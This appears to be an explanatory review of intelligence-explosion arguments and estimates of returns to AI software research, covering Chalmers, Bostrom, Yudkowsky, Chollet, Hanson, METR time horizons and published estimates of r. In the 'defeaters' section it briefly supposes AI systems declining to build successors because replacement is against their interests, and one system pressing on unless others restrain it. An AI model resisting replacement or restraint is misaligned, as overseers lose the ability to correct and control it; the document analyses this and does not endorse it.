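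Whether research effort is harmful does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. If more research leaves a developer with a worse system, capability falls on every measure that ranks the systems correctly. The developer's profit or loss does not depend on the scale either, because it is measured in money.

### Elo ratings and logarithms

There is no agreed scale for intelligence itself, as opposed to efficiency. One of the two obstacles Ord identifies is disagreement over what to rank. AI researchers usually test which tasks a system can do, but François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for AI, argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On his view, a system that needs a thousand examples to learn a game is less intelligent than one that plays equally well after ten.

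The other obstacle is that a ranking, even one everyone agrees on, does not determine how far apart the numbers should be. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3.5 to hold informative conversations and adding a simple interface. Most people would call ChatGPT a better product than the original model, but it is hard to say whether it was 10% better or ten times better.

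The problem arises even with an unusually good scale, as in the earlier example of chess programs, whose progress is linear in Elo ratings and exponential in odds. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that 400 points correspond to tenfold odds. A program that gains 50 Elo points every year therefore becomes about 33% stronger every year, and Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description.

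Taking a logarithm changes a scale more drastically than raising it to a power. If dA/dt = kA and B = log A, then dB/dt = k, so the exponent on the right-hand side drops from 1 to 0. Replacing A with A^s leaves the threshold for a falling growth rate unchanged, but replacing A with log A moves it. Ord also describes a score that rises as t^10 on one measure and as 10 log t on another. The first score grows about a thousandfold between year 10 and year 20, and adds far more points between year 20 and year 30. The second gains about 7 points in the first of those decades and 4 in the next. An observer could report increasing or diminishing returns from the same record, depending on the measure.

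Elo ratings also have an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction the same but change every percentage growth rate. On such a scale, we can ask whether yearly gains in points are shrinking, but not whether the growth rate is falling. For a measure that is arbitrary up to a power, such as A in the earlier table, we can ask whether the growth rate is falling, but not whether yearly gains are shrinking.

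### Measures that reach infinity

Ord finds that even taking the logarithm of a measure doesn't change the date at which it becomes infinite. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A, its square root and its logarithm are all similar in this sense, so if one becomes infinite at a certain date, the others do at the same date, although they may look very different beforehand. For example, the system with q = 2 that starts at 100 and becomes infinite at year 5 has a level of 5,000 at year 4.9. By then its natural logarithm has risen only from 4.6 to 8.5, but it also becomes infinite at year 5.

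Other pairs of measures differ because one has a maximum and the other does not. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures, but they can also use its reliability, the share of jobs it completes without a failure. Suppose an AI system does hour-long jobs and is equally likely to fail at every moment. It completes 90.5% of jobs if its mean time between failures is 10 hours, 99.0% if it is 100 hours, and 99.9% if it is 1,000 hours. The first tenfold increase raises reliability by 8.5 percentage points, and the second by only 0.9.

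If the mean time between failures went to infinity at some date, reliability would reach 100% on that date, and nothing impossible would have happened. Ord compares this to the infinity in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which appeared at the event horizon, the black hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and not from the black hole.

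Infinite computational efficiency might be just as limited in its effects, because no algorithm can cleanly score the results of some tasks. Anyone who forecasts that some measure of AI will "explode" therefore has to say what else would rise with it.

### METR's time horizon as a measure of capability

The most widely used measure of general AI capability is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives software tasks to human professionals and AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is how long the professionals take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the AI takes to do it.

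UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian define the measure using a success curve, which gives the probability that a system completes a task of a given length. The probability falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which it reaches 50%. A task's length is usually the average time that successful human testers took. METR had no usable human times for 29% of its 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

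Some choices in this method matter little for growth. Using an 80% success rate instead of 50% gives much shorter horizons, but *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that in METR's original data the two horizons doubled every 213 and 212 days, respectively. The shape of the success curve also seems to matter little. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with a simple exponential decline on a set of mathematical problems. Both ranked the AI systems in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. However, the paper describes METR's curve as a convenient formula that does not explain how a system's reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

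Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equal steps in capability. METR's charts use a logarithmic axis, so a tenfold increase in time horizon looks the same wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

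Suppose a developer made those two jumps in succession, using the same amount of research for each. Its returns would stay constant on METR's scale but increase on a scale of difficulty. Both results would be consistent with the exponential trend in horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute.

They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to human time. After they shifted and rescaled the scores, the plot was almost identical to METR's original chart. METR's figures may therefore track a general ability score, similar to an Elo rating, more closely than they track human time. On that reading, AI ability has risen roughly linearly while horizons have risen exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, uses the same family of statistical methods but doesn't convert the result to human time. This lets it cover more kinds of task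 but makes its units harder to interpret.

The time horizon is also close to a mean time between failures. If a system is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task (counted in human time), its 50% horizon is 0.69 times the mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would then mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, however long the task. Ord argues that such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve harder problems with far less computing power. METR could not observe an infinite horizon with its current tasks, which do not support estimates beyond 16 hours.

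Tadepalli connects horizons to the research loop by converting them into the share of AI research that AI can do. The conversion assumes that a system can complete every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It also assumes that long tasks become rarer in a regular way, so that each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli's central estimate of that fraction is 60%.

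If people still have to do half of the research, each doubling of the horizon cuts their share by a factor of 2.5, to 20%, then 8%, then about 3%. The share that AI can do rises from 50% to 80%, 92% and 97%. Measured by AI's share, which cannot exceed 100%, returns diminish quickly. But if every task is essential and AI does its own part in unlimited quantity, returns to a longer horizon do not diminish when measured by the amount of research the same human staff can support. That amount grows 2.5 times with each doubling, because the staff have 2.5 times fewer tasks to cover.

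The assumption of a sharp cut-off is doubtful for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that length is a weak predictor of whether an AI system will succeed. The 60% figure is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 30% to 73%. No public list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimated the figure from the lengths of 96 METR tasks. Anthropic has rated 378 categories of its own research work, but it has published only the totals.

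## The argument that intelligence keeps paying for itself

Philosophers and AI theorists argued for an intelligence explosion long before anyone fitted growth equations to AI research. Their general argument has four premises:

- AI systems will become better than people at designing AI systems.
- A designer's ability to create intelligent systems rises at least in proportion to its own intelligence.
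- Improvements do not get harder to find faster than designers get better at finding them.
- Nothing stops the process early.

Good's 1965 argument had only one explicit premise, that machines would surpass people at design. Later writers added the other premises it needs, but their versions differ enough that an objection can refute one without applying to another.

### The proportionality thesis

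In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

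He gives two main reasons to expect AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster, and if other methods fail, they could copy a brain in software. AI+ follows if engineers can extend the method that produced AI. They could extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm, but copying brains more exactly would not make the copies more intelligent.

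To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers imagines a chain of designers, each of which creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed amount. The chain depends on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the formal version, G(a) is system a's level of some ability, and G′(a) is the highest level of that ability a system designed by a could have. Whenever a has more of the ability than b, the thesis requires that

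G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

If people can build a system with 1.1 times their own ability, that system can build one with at least 1.1 times its own, and so on. A hundredfold increase takes 49 such steps. The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach AI++. The ability could also be something other than intelligence, such as programming skill, provided that systems with much more of it also got better at things people care about.

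The proportionality thesis concerns how good a successor each system can design, not how long the design takes. In the earlier example, λ = 1 and β = 3, so r is 1/3. Every system in the chain can still design one that is 10% better, but each step takes 21% longer than the one before. If the first step took a year, the 49th would take more than 9,000 years, and the whole chain about 54,000. The thesis can therefore be true even when r is far below 1. Chalmers gets his timescale of decades from a separate premise, that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. A one-off gain in speed shortens every step by the same factor, but later steps still take longer than earlier ones.

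He thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious way the thesis itself could fail. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and perhaps eventually none. Intelligence in such a chain would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point. Claiming that a ceiling like this exists is much stronger than claiming that r is below 1.

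Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He contrasts Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This suggests that talent matters a great deal at a given moment. But we can't infer anything about β from it, because it compares two people facing the same problems rather than one field at two stages of difficulty.

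Two years later, Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, responded to 26 commentaries. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller increases converges to a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument specifies a minimum increase at each step, so a critic has to show that systems could not keep achieving it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. If we could train a "superteacher" who was better than every existing teacher, including at training teachers, there would be a "teaching explosion", which few people expect. A teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any of them can learn. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish proportionality. Chalmers acknowledged that he had no knockdown argument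 for the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

### Adding difficulty to the argument

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has an explicit term for difficulty:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly a system resists improvement. Bostrom expects an AI to supply most of the effort for its own improvement after a certain point, so optimisation power rises with intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if it falls. He argues that recalcitrance might be low at the critical stage, for example because a system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb a large store of human knowledge.

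If optimisation power is proportional to A, constant recalcitrance means that β = 1 and r = 1. This puts the system exactly on the threshold, so the assumption is less neutral than it sounds. For r to exceed 1, each additional point of A must take less effort than the one before. Bostrom's formula also fits any history of progress, since one can always choose a path for recalcitrance that reproduces it. It shows forecasters what to estimate but provides no evidence for any particular estimate.

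In a forum post, *Takeoff Speed: Simple Asymptotics in a Toy Model*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth explored the effect of difficulty. In his model, an AI does research at a rate proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence depends on the total research done so far, raised to the power r, the returns ratio. The table shows five versions of the model, which all start at 100 and improve at first by 20 points a year.

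| r | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 50 | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 173 | 224 | 458 | Square root |
| 1/2 | 200 | 300 | 1,100 | Linear |
| 2/3 | 225 | 400 | 3,600 | Quadratic |
| 1 | 272 | 739 | 2.2 million | Exponential |
| 2 | 400 | no finite value | no finite value | Hyperbolic |

Every row has the same feedback, in which a more intelligent system does more research. The rows differ only in difficulty, and that is enough to turn an explosion into progress that slows every year. In a still more pessimistic version, intelligence rises only with the logarithm of cumulative research. It remains below 17 after a million steps and would take about 370 billion steps to reach 30.

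Roth concluded that exponential growth requires research to have no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. Readers objected that he had treated a breakthrough as adding a fixed number of points, when in practice a clever trick often raises efficiency by a percentage. Roth agreed that this made r = 1 more plausible than he had supposed.

Suppose each breakthrough makes a system 10% more efficient. If every breakthrough takes the same amount of work, β is 0 and growth is hyperbolic. If each takes 10% more work than the last, β is 1 and growth is exponential. If each takes 21% more, β is 2, r is 1/2, and growth is linear. Whether AI explodes in this model depends on a difference of a few percentage points in how fast the work increases, and no one can determine that rate by reasoning about feedback alone.

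### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky looks to the origin of human intelligence for evidence of how hard it is to increase intelligence. He groups opinions by the value of k, a multiplication factor borrowed from nuclear reactors. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. A system that does w units of work on itself gains log(w), so a million units produce a gain of 13.8, and putting that gain back into research adds only about 0.00001. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up economic growth. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains almost immediately.

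The reactor also shows why the speed of reinvestment matters. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor appeared after a delay, and the chain reaction needed them to keep going. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Yudkowsky compares an AI that rewrites its own code to the faster reactor, and one that has to wait for new chip factories to the slower one.

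Yudkowsky uses the fossil record to argue for an intelligence explosion. *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo sapiens* about 1.8 million years after that. If each advance in intelligence had taken ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval would have been far longer than the first. He concedes that the three species are convenient markers and that nobody has measured how much intelligence rose between them.

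His argument from brain size does not depend on those markers. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses. Instead, brains in the human lineage grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. More efficient brains apparently made further brain growth more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

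Yudkowsky draws partly on population genetics to answer the objection that selection for intelligence grew stronger over time, so that each million years contained more evolutionary effort. A single mutation with a fitness advantage of s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, the chance is 6% and the time about 770 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance is 0.6% and the time about 7,700 generations. If mutations for intelligence had become much less useful, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped. He makes one exception for competition for mates, which might have rewarded tiny gains in intelligence out of proportion to their practical use.

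Natural selection improved brains but did not get better at designing them as they improved. Yudkowsky interprets the evolutionary record as showing that intelligence rose at a steady or somewhat increasing rate under this pressure. An AI that improved itself would also become a better designer, so he expects its progress to accelerate sharply.

In the growth equation, however, a straight line under constant effort means that β is 1. If research effort is then proportional to A and λ is 1, q and r are both 1, so growth is only exponential, at a constant percentage rate. Yudkowsky himself suggests that stronger selection could explain why part of the record looks faster than linear. A straight line leads to an explosion only if research ability rises faster than intelligence. For example, if doubling a system's intelligence made it worth four times as many researchers, rather than twice as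 many, q would be 2.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees offers some support for that assumption, but Yudkowsky also gives the case against it. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on knowledge through language, so much of their success may come from crossing a threshold once, after which discoveries accumulate. A further increase in brainpower might not bring a comparable gain. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed the threshold, because they cannot copy a complete skill from one brain to another, which AI systems could do.

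The difficulty of improving intelligence may also rise differently for engineers than it did for evolution. Yudkowsky would be astonished if people took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution took vastly longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to make the remaining improvements. But the fossil record ends at human intelligence. For levels above that, he relies on how poorly designed human thinking seems (most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads) and on the lack of any known reason for difficulty to rise sharply just past the human level. The evidence from evolution counts against a fizzle in which every equal gain requires ten times as much investment as the last, but it is too coarse to distinguish an r of 0.8 from an r of 1.5.

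### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* disputes the idea that one can keep raising a system's intelligence by improving its "brain". He argues that intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture, and that these limit what a mind can do however good its design. For example, he says that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve anything exceptional, and that most of a person's ability comes from knowledge and tools that other people created.

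Chalmers replies to similar objections that developers can also give an AI a body and a culture, by putting it in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating the surroundings. This answers the claim that a disembodied AI could never be intelligent. It is a weaker answer to the claim that improving one part of a system brings ever smaller gains if the rest stays the same. For an AI that does AI research, the environment consists largely of computers, code, data and experiments, and a better AI can improve some of these itself. Whether those it can't improve slow progress enough to push r below 1 depends on how well AI labour can replace them, so the objection leaves r unknown until someone measures this.

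Chollet's other argument is that civilisation already improves itself. Scientists use science to build better instruments and computers, which help them do more science. The resources going into science have grown exponentially, but he judges that it has progressed at a roughly steady pace. He gives several reasons, including that discoveries get harder and that larger fields are harder to coordinate.

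If scientific progress is linear on the scale that matters for AI, r is very likely below 1. In Jones's equation with a positive r, exponentially growing effort makes A grow exponentially. Linear growth would require difficulty to rise more steeply than the equation allows, and r would fall towards zero. However, Chollet is judging the importance of discoveries, which has no natural unit. Without a way to convert importance into research ability, his observation is compatible with an r on either side of 1. Suppose the number of scientists doubles every fifteen years, and each fifteen-year period brings discoveries of equal importance. If each period's discoveries double what technology can do, r is 1. If they raise it by 20%, r is about 0.26, and if they quadruple it, r is 2.

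Yudkowsky accepts much of the observation. A self-described "true cynic," he suspects that in many fields exponentially greater investment yields roughly constant yearly progress. But he blames social factors, which he thinks reduce the average scientist's contribution about as fast as new scientists arrive, while Chollet puts more weight on the difficulty of the problems. An r of 0.32 is compatible with either explanation, but the implications for AI differ. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, ideas get much harder to find, and AI researchers would face the same difficulty. If λ is 0.32 and β is 1, human scientists get in one another's way, and AI systems that coordinated well enough to raise λ to 1 would also raise r to 1.

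### Falling research productivity

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has answered the case for scepticism. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, until it brings about a discontinuity in human history. If the hypothesis were true, Thorstad expects that these systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

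His objection from research productivity draws on Bloom and colleagues' finding that it takes more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. If good ideas get harder to find, a more intelligent AI may need all its extra ability just to keep up the pace. A defender of the hypothesis then has to explain why AI research would be an exception to a pattern found across the economy.

Falling research productivity shows that β is above 0, but r is below 1 only if β is also greater than λ. Chip research, the most famous example, still has an r of about 5. The objection does hold for the US economy as a whole, where r is about 0.32. A software explosion would therefore fail if AI research resembles the average industry, but not if it resembles chip research. Thorstad's criticism of the existing arguments is stronger than any direct estimate drawn from it, since Chalmers concedes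 that he cannot prove the crucial thesis.

One of Yudkowsky's replies to sceptics also needs qualifying, because exponential progress in a field does not by itself rule out an r below 1. He imagines human engineers who double computing speed in eighteen months and then move onto the computers they design. The next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and speed becomes infinite after thirty-six months in total. He doesn't trust the numbers, but argues that if the difficulty of improving chips rose smoothly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have improved them more slowly than exponentially, which they did not. This would be true if the number of engineers had stayed constant. When it grows, even an r of 0.32 allows steady exponential progress. Yudkowsky is still right about chips, whose performance grew faster than the industry's investment.

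### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single system could improve itself far ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog starting in late 2008. In Hanson's view, progress comes mainly from many small innovations, most of them useful only in particular settings, which many firms develop and then sell to or copy from one another. A project that tried to do everything itself would lose access to most of them. Yudkowsky describes Hanson as believing that k would stay slightly above 1, as in the world economy, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed this description.

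Yudkowsky replies that every past gain from agriculture, science and computing went to people who could not use it to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do both. He also thinks that civilisation applies less intelligence to any one problem than its population suggests, because few people are scientists, few scientists work on the same problem, and those who do duplicate one another's work. As an example of how poorly people pool their intelligence, he cites Garry Kasparov's chess victory over "the World", a large group who voted on their moves.

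If innovation is spread across many firms, as Hanson argues, one laboratory may be unable to pull ahead, but an explosion is still possible. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.7 in the growth equation. If AI improves across the whole industry and does all the research, q is 1.3 and progress accelerates. Now suppose only one company's systems improve, and a 1% rise in its AI labour adds only 0.5% to the total effort behind its progress. For that company, q is 1 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, and its progress slows in percentage terms.

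Hanson expects AI to speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted in 1998 that the world economy's doubling time would fall from roughly two decades to between a month and a year. In response to Chalmers, Hanson called the prediction of AI++ too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce intelligence that high anyway. Chalmers pointed out that at three points a decade, IQ scores would rise only 90 points in three centuries.

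### What could stop the process

Even if returns are high enough, something else could stop the process. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and divides them into unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters or shortages of energy and money, and lack of motivation. People might decide to prohibit further development. AI+ systems might decline to create successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they realised that being replaced was not in their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. But he adds that a single AI+ determined to create a better one might restart the process, though only if it came before other AI+ systems that could restrain it.

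A prohibition leaves capability unchanged, whatever the value of r. The objections about difficulty, environment and dispersed innovation don't imply that more research would make AI worse either. Chollet's point about coordination comes closest, because a laboratory could in principle become so crowded that new researchers hindered the others more than they contributed. But he uses it to explain why extra effort yields less progress, and AI still improves even if an exponentially growing workforce produces only steady progress.

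Chalmers's discussion of disasters contains one possible route to a negative marginal return. He cannot rule out that artificial systems will cause a catastrophe severe enough to end technological progress. If additional research produced such a system, and the catastrophe destroyed the computers and expertise needed to run advanced AI, capability would end up lower than it would have been without that research. He does not estimate how likely this is.

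## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate the returns ratio, r, from years when people did the work. They compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Central estimates for AI and related software run from about 0.8 to 4. Most uncertainty ranges include 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown.

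### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2. The method comes from Jones's equation. Dividing both sides of that equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = δR^λ A^(−β)

If effort grows at a rate of g_R, then g_A itself grows or shrinks at a rate of

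λg_R − βg_A

Progress is steady when this is zero. In that case λg_R equals βg_A, and so

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

The shortcut of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives the wrong r when progress is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose r is 1 in some field, and both efficiency and research effort have been growing by 30% a year. If investors raise the growth of effort to 60%, the growth of efficiency takes years to catch up, so an analyst who divides the two rates straight away gets 0.5. If investors instead cut the growth of effort to 15%, the analyst gets 2.

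Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable assumption about the past, because algorithms have improved fairly smoothly. They do not expect the assumption to hold if AI begins to speed up its own development.

A laboratory's research effort combines researchers, computing power for experiments and, more recently, computing power to run AI agents. To estimate how fast total effort grows, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of the budget. They assume that the laboratory divides its budget efficiently, so that an extra dollar buys the same amount of progress whichever input it goes to. A 1% increase in an input that takes two thirds of the budget then raises total effort by two thirds of a per cent.

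### Computer chess and four other fields

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an early attempt to measure r for software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. The Stockfish project estimates how many Elo points each update adds, and the researchers converted these gains into computing time. For example, an update that improves the program's play as much as doubling its thinking time would count as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes.

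These data follow Stockfish over time, so the researchers could estimate r without assuming steady progress. Their estimate was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above it. *Estimating Idea Production* says that simply dividing the growth rates would probably have given a much higher number. Epoch AI treats the result as weak evidence against a software explosion, if AI research is at all like building a chess engine.

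Even in chess, it is hard to be sure that more effort caused more progress. Developers may run more tests because someone has just found a promising idea, in which case progress is partly causing the effort. Erdil and his co-authors could not correct for this, so they described their evidence as weak, although the link between tests and progress was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

For four other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. For each, they started with a broad range of plausible values for r and updated it on that single average, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field. The table gives the results. The interval for chess is based on its standard error.

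| Field | What efficiency measures | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing time for a given strength of play | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Computer vision | Computing power for training | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Experience a system needs to learn a task | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Running time | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Running time | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |

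SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Eth and Davidson point out that neither usually relies on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, and that the chess algorithms in the study did not either. Computer vision does, which makes it the closest match to current AI research, but its estimate rests on a single growth rate, and the data are much weaker than those for chess.

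Other models soon adopted these early figures. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, used 1.25 as its default, as a typical value across the software fields. A default of 0.83 would have put the model on the other side of the threshold.

### Adjusting the vision estimate

Eth and Davidson argued in March 2025 that the true r for AI software was higher than the estimate for training efficiency in computer vision, because that estimate leaves out much of what makes AI systems better at research. Developers also improve their models after the main phase of training, for instance by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools, and these gains multiply with gains in training. Anthropic had informally estimated that such improvements were equivalent to tripling training compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold yearly gain from better training algorithms.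 Counting both would roughly double the growth of A and so double r. Eth and Davidson thought new capabilities might plausibly double it again. Their best guess was that r lay between about 1 and 4.

The first doubling assumes that research effort on both kinds of improvement grew at the same rate as the number of vision researchers. But work on improving language models after training was a small field until recently and probably grew faster, which would lower the estimate of r.

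As a cross-check, Eth and Davidson looked at algorithms in general. A survey of algorithms for large problems found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson urged particular caution about this estimate because few of these people were trying to invent better algorithms.

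In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned the argument into a series of explicit adjustments. They again started from computer vision and tried to estimate what the returns would be when AI first takes over all AI research.

| Adjustment | Reason | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Capability | Doubling training efficiency also allows a more capable model, and the whole gain is worth about two doublings in the number of AI researchers | 2.8 |
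| Post-training | Fine-tuning, prompting and agent software improve as well | 4 |
| Fixed computing power | Researchers can no longer run more experiments each year | 3 |
| Fixed scale | Researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas that each larger scale of hardware opens up | 1.7 |
| Worsening returns | Software gets closer to its limits before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments nearly triple r, and the downward ones then cut it by 70%, so r ends up close to where it began. Small changes in any step can move it across the threshold. Davidson and Houlden used two kinds of evidence to estimate the value of extra capability. Small machine learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency was worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of researchers, while studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and they chose 2. With the other adjustments unchanged, the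 final r would be about 1.02 using 1.7 and about 1.5 using 2.5.

In the fixed-scale adjustment, r changes in proportion to the measured pace of progress. Epoch AI had found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI had found that the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden preferred the slower figure because it excludes ideas that work only on ever larger hardware, so they multiplied r by 9/16. They noted that the true rate at a fixed scale might be slightly faster, because the hardware needed to reach a fixed level of performance shrinks over time.

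Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, and give a probability of about 60% that it is above 1. Under their median assumptions about duplicated work and the contribution of computing power, each doubling takes 3% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, 14% less if r is 3.6, and 37% more if r is 0.4.

### Estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated returns for language models, the technology that most people expect to automate AI research. They first repeated the 2024 method, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates were 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, the latter slightly below the earlier figure of 1.4. The 90% interval for language models was entirely above 1, but all the intervals were wide, and those for different fields overlapped.

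Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure of effort, based on the staff and computing power of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. From its 2024 accounts, they estimated that computing power made up 59% to 75% of research spending, and settled on two thirds. As continuous growth rates, the inputs grew by 1.3 and 0.85 a year, so research effort grew by

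0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

or about 3.2-fold a year. Over the same period, the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year, a continuous rate of 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

The two methods give estimates of 1.89 and 0.96 for the same technology. The first estimate supports a software explosion and the second narrowly contradicts it. The methods differ mainly in whether they measure research effort by papers or by a laboratory's inputs.

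Both figures describe a period in which laboratories kept adding computing power for experiments. If that supply stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers grew, Ho and Whitfill calculate that every estimate should fall by a factor of three, to below 1, because labour would account for only a third of research effort. Davidson and Houlden lowered their figure only from 4 to 3 to account for the same problem. They argued that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the leading models, so added computing power had never let laboratories run many more of them each year.

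### How the pace of software progress moves r

Estimates of how fast AI software improves differ even more than estimates of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimated gain of threefold a year from better pretraining, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

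The table shows the values of r that these rates imply if research effort doubles, triples or quadruples each year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples | r if effort quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
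| 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.66 |

If effort triples each year, r is 0.83 with the 2.5-fold estimate and 1.14 with the 3.5-fold one. That difference is small by the standards of this field, but it changes the forecast from slowdown to acceleration. Tadepalli, who estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, found the same sensitivity in simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

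### Faults in the data

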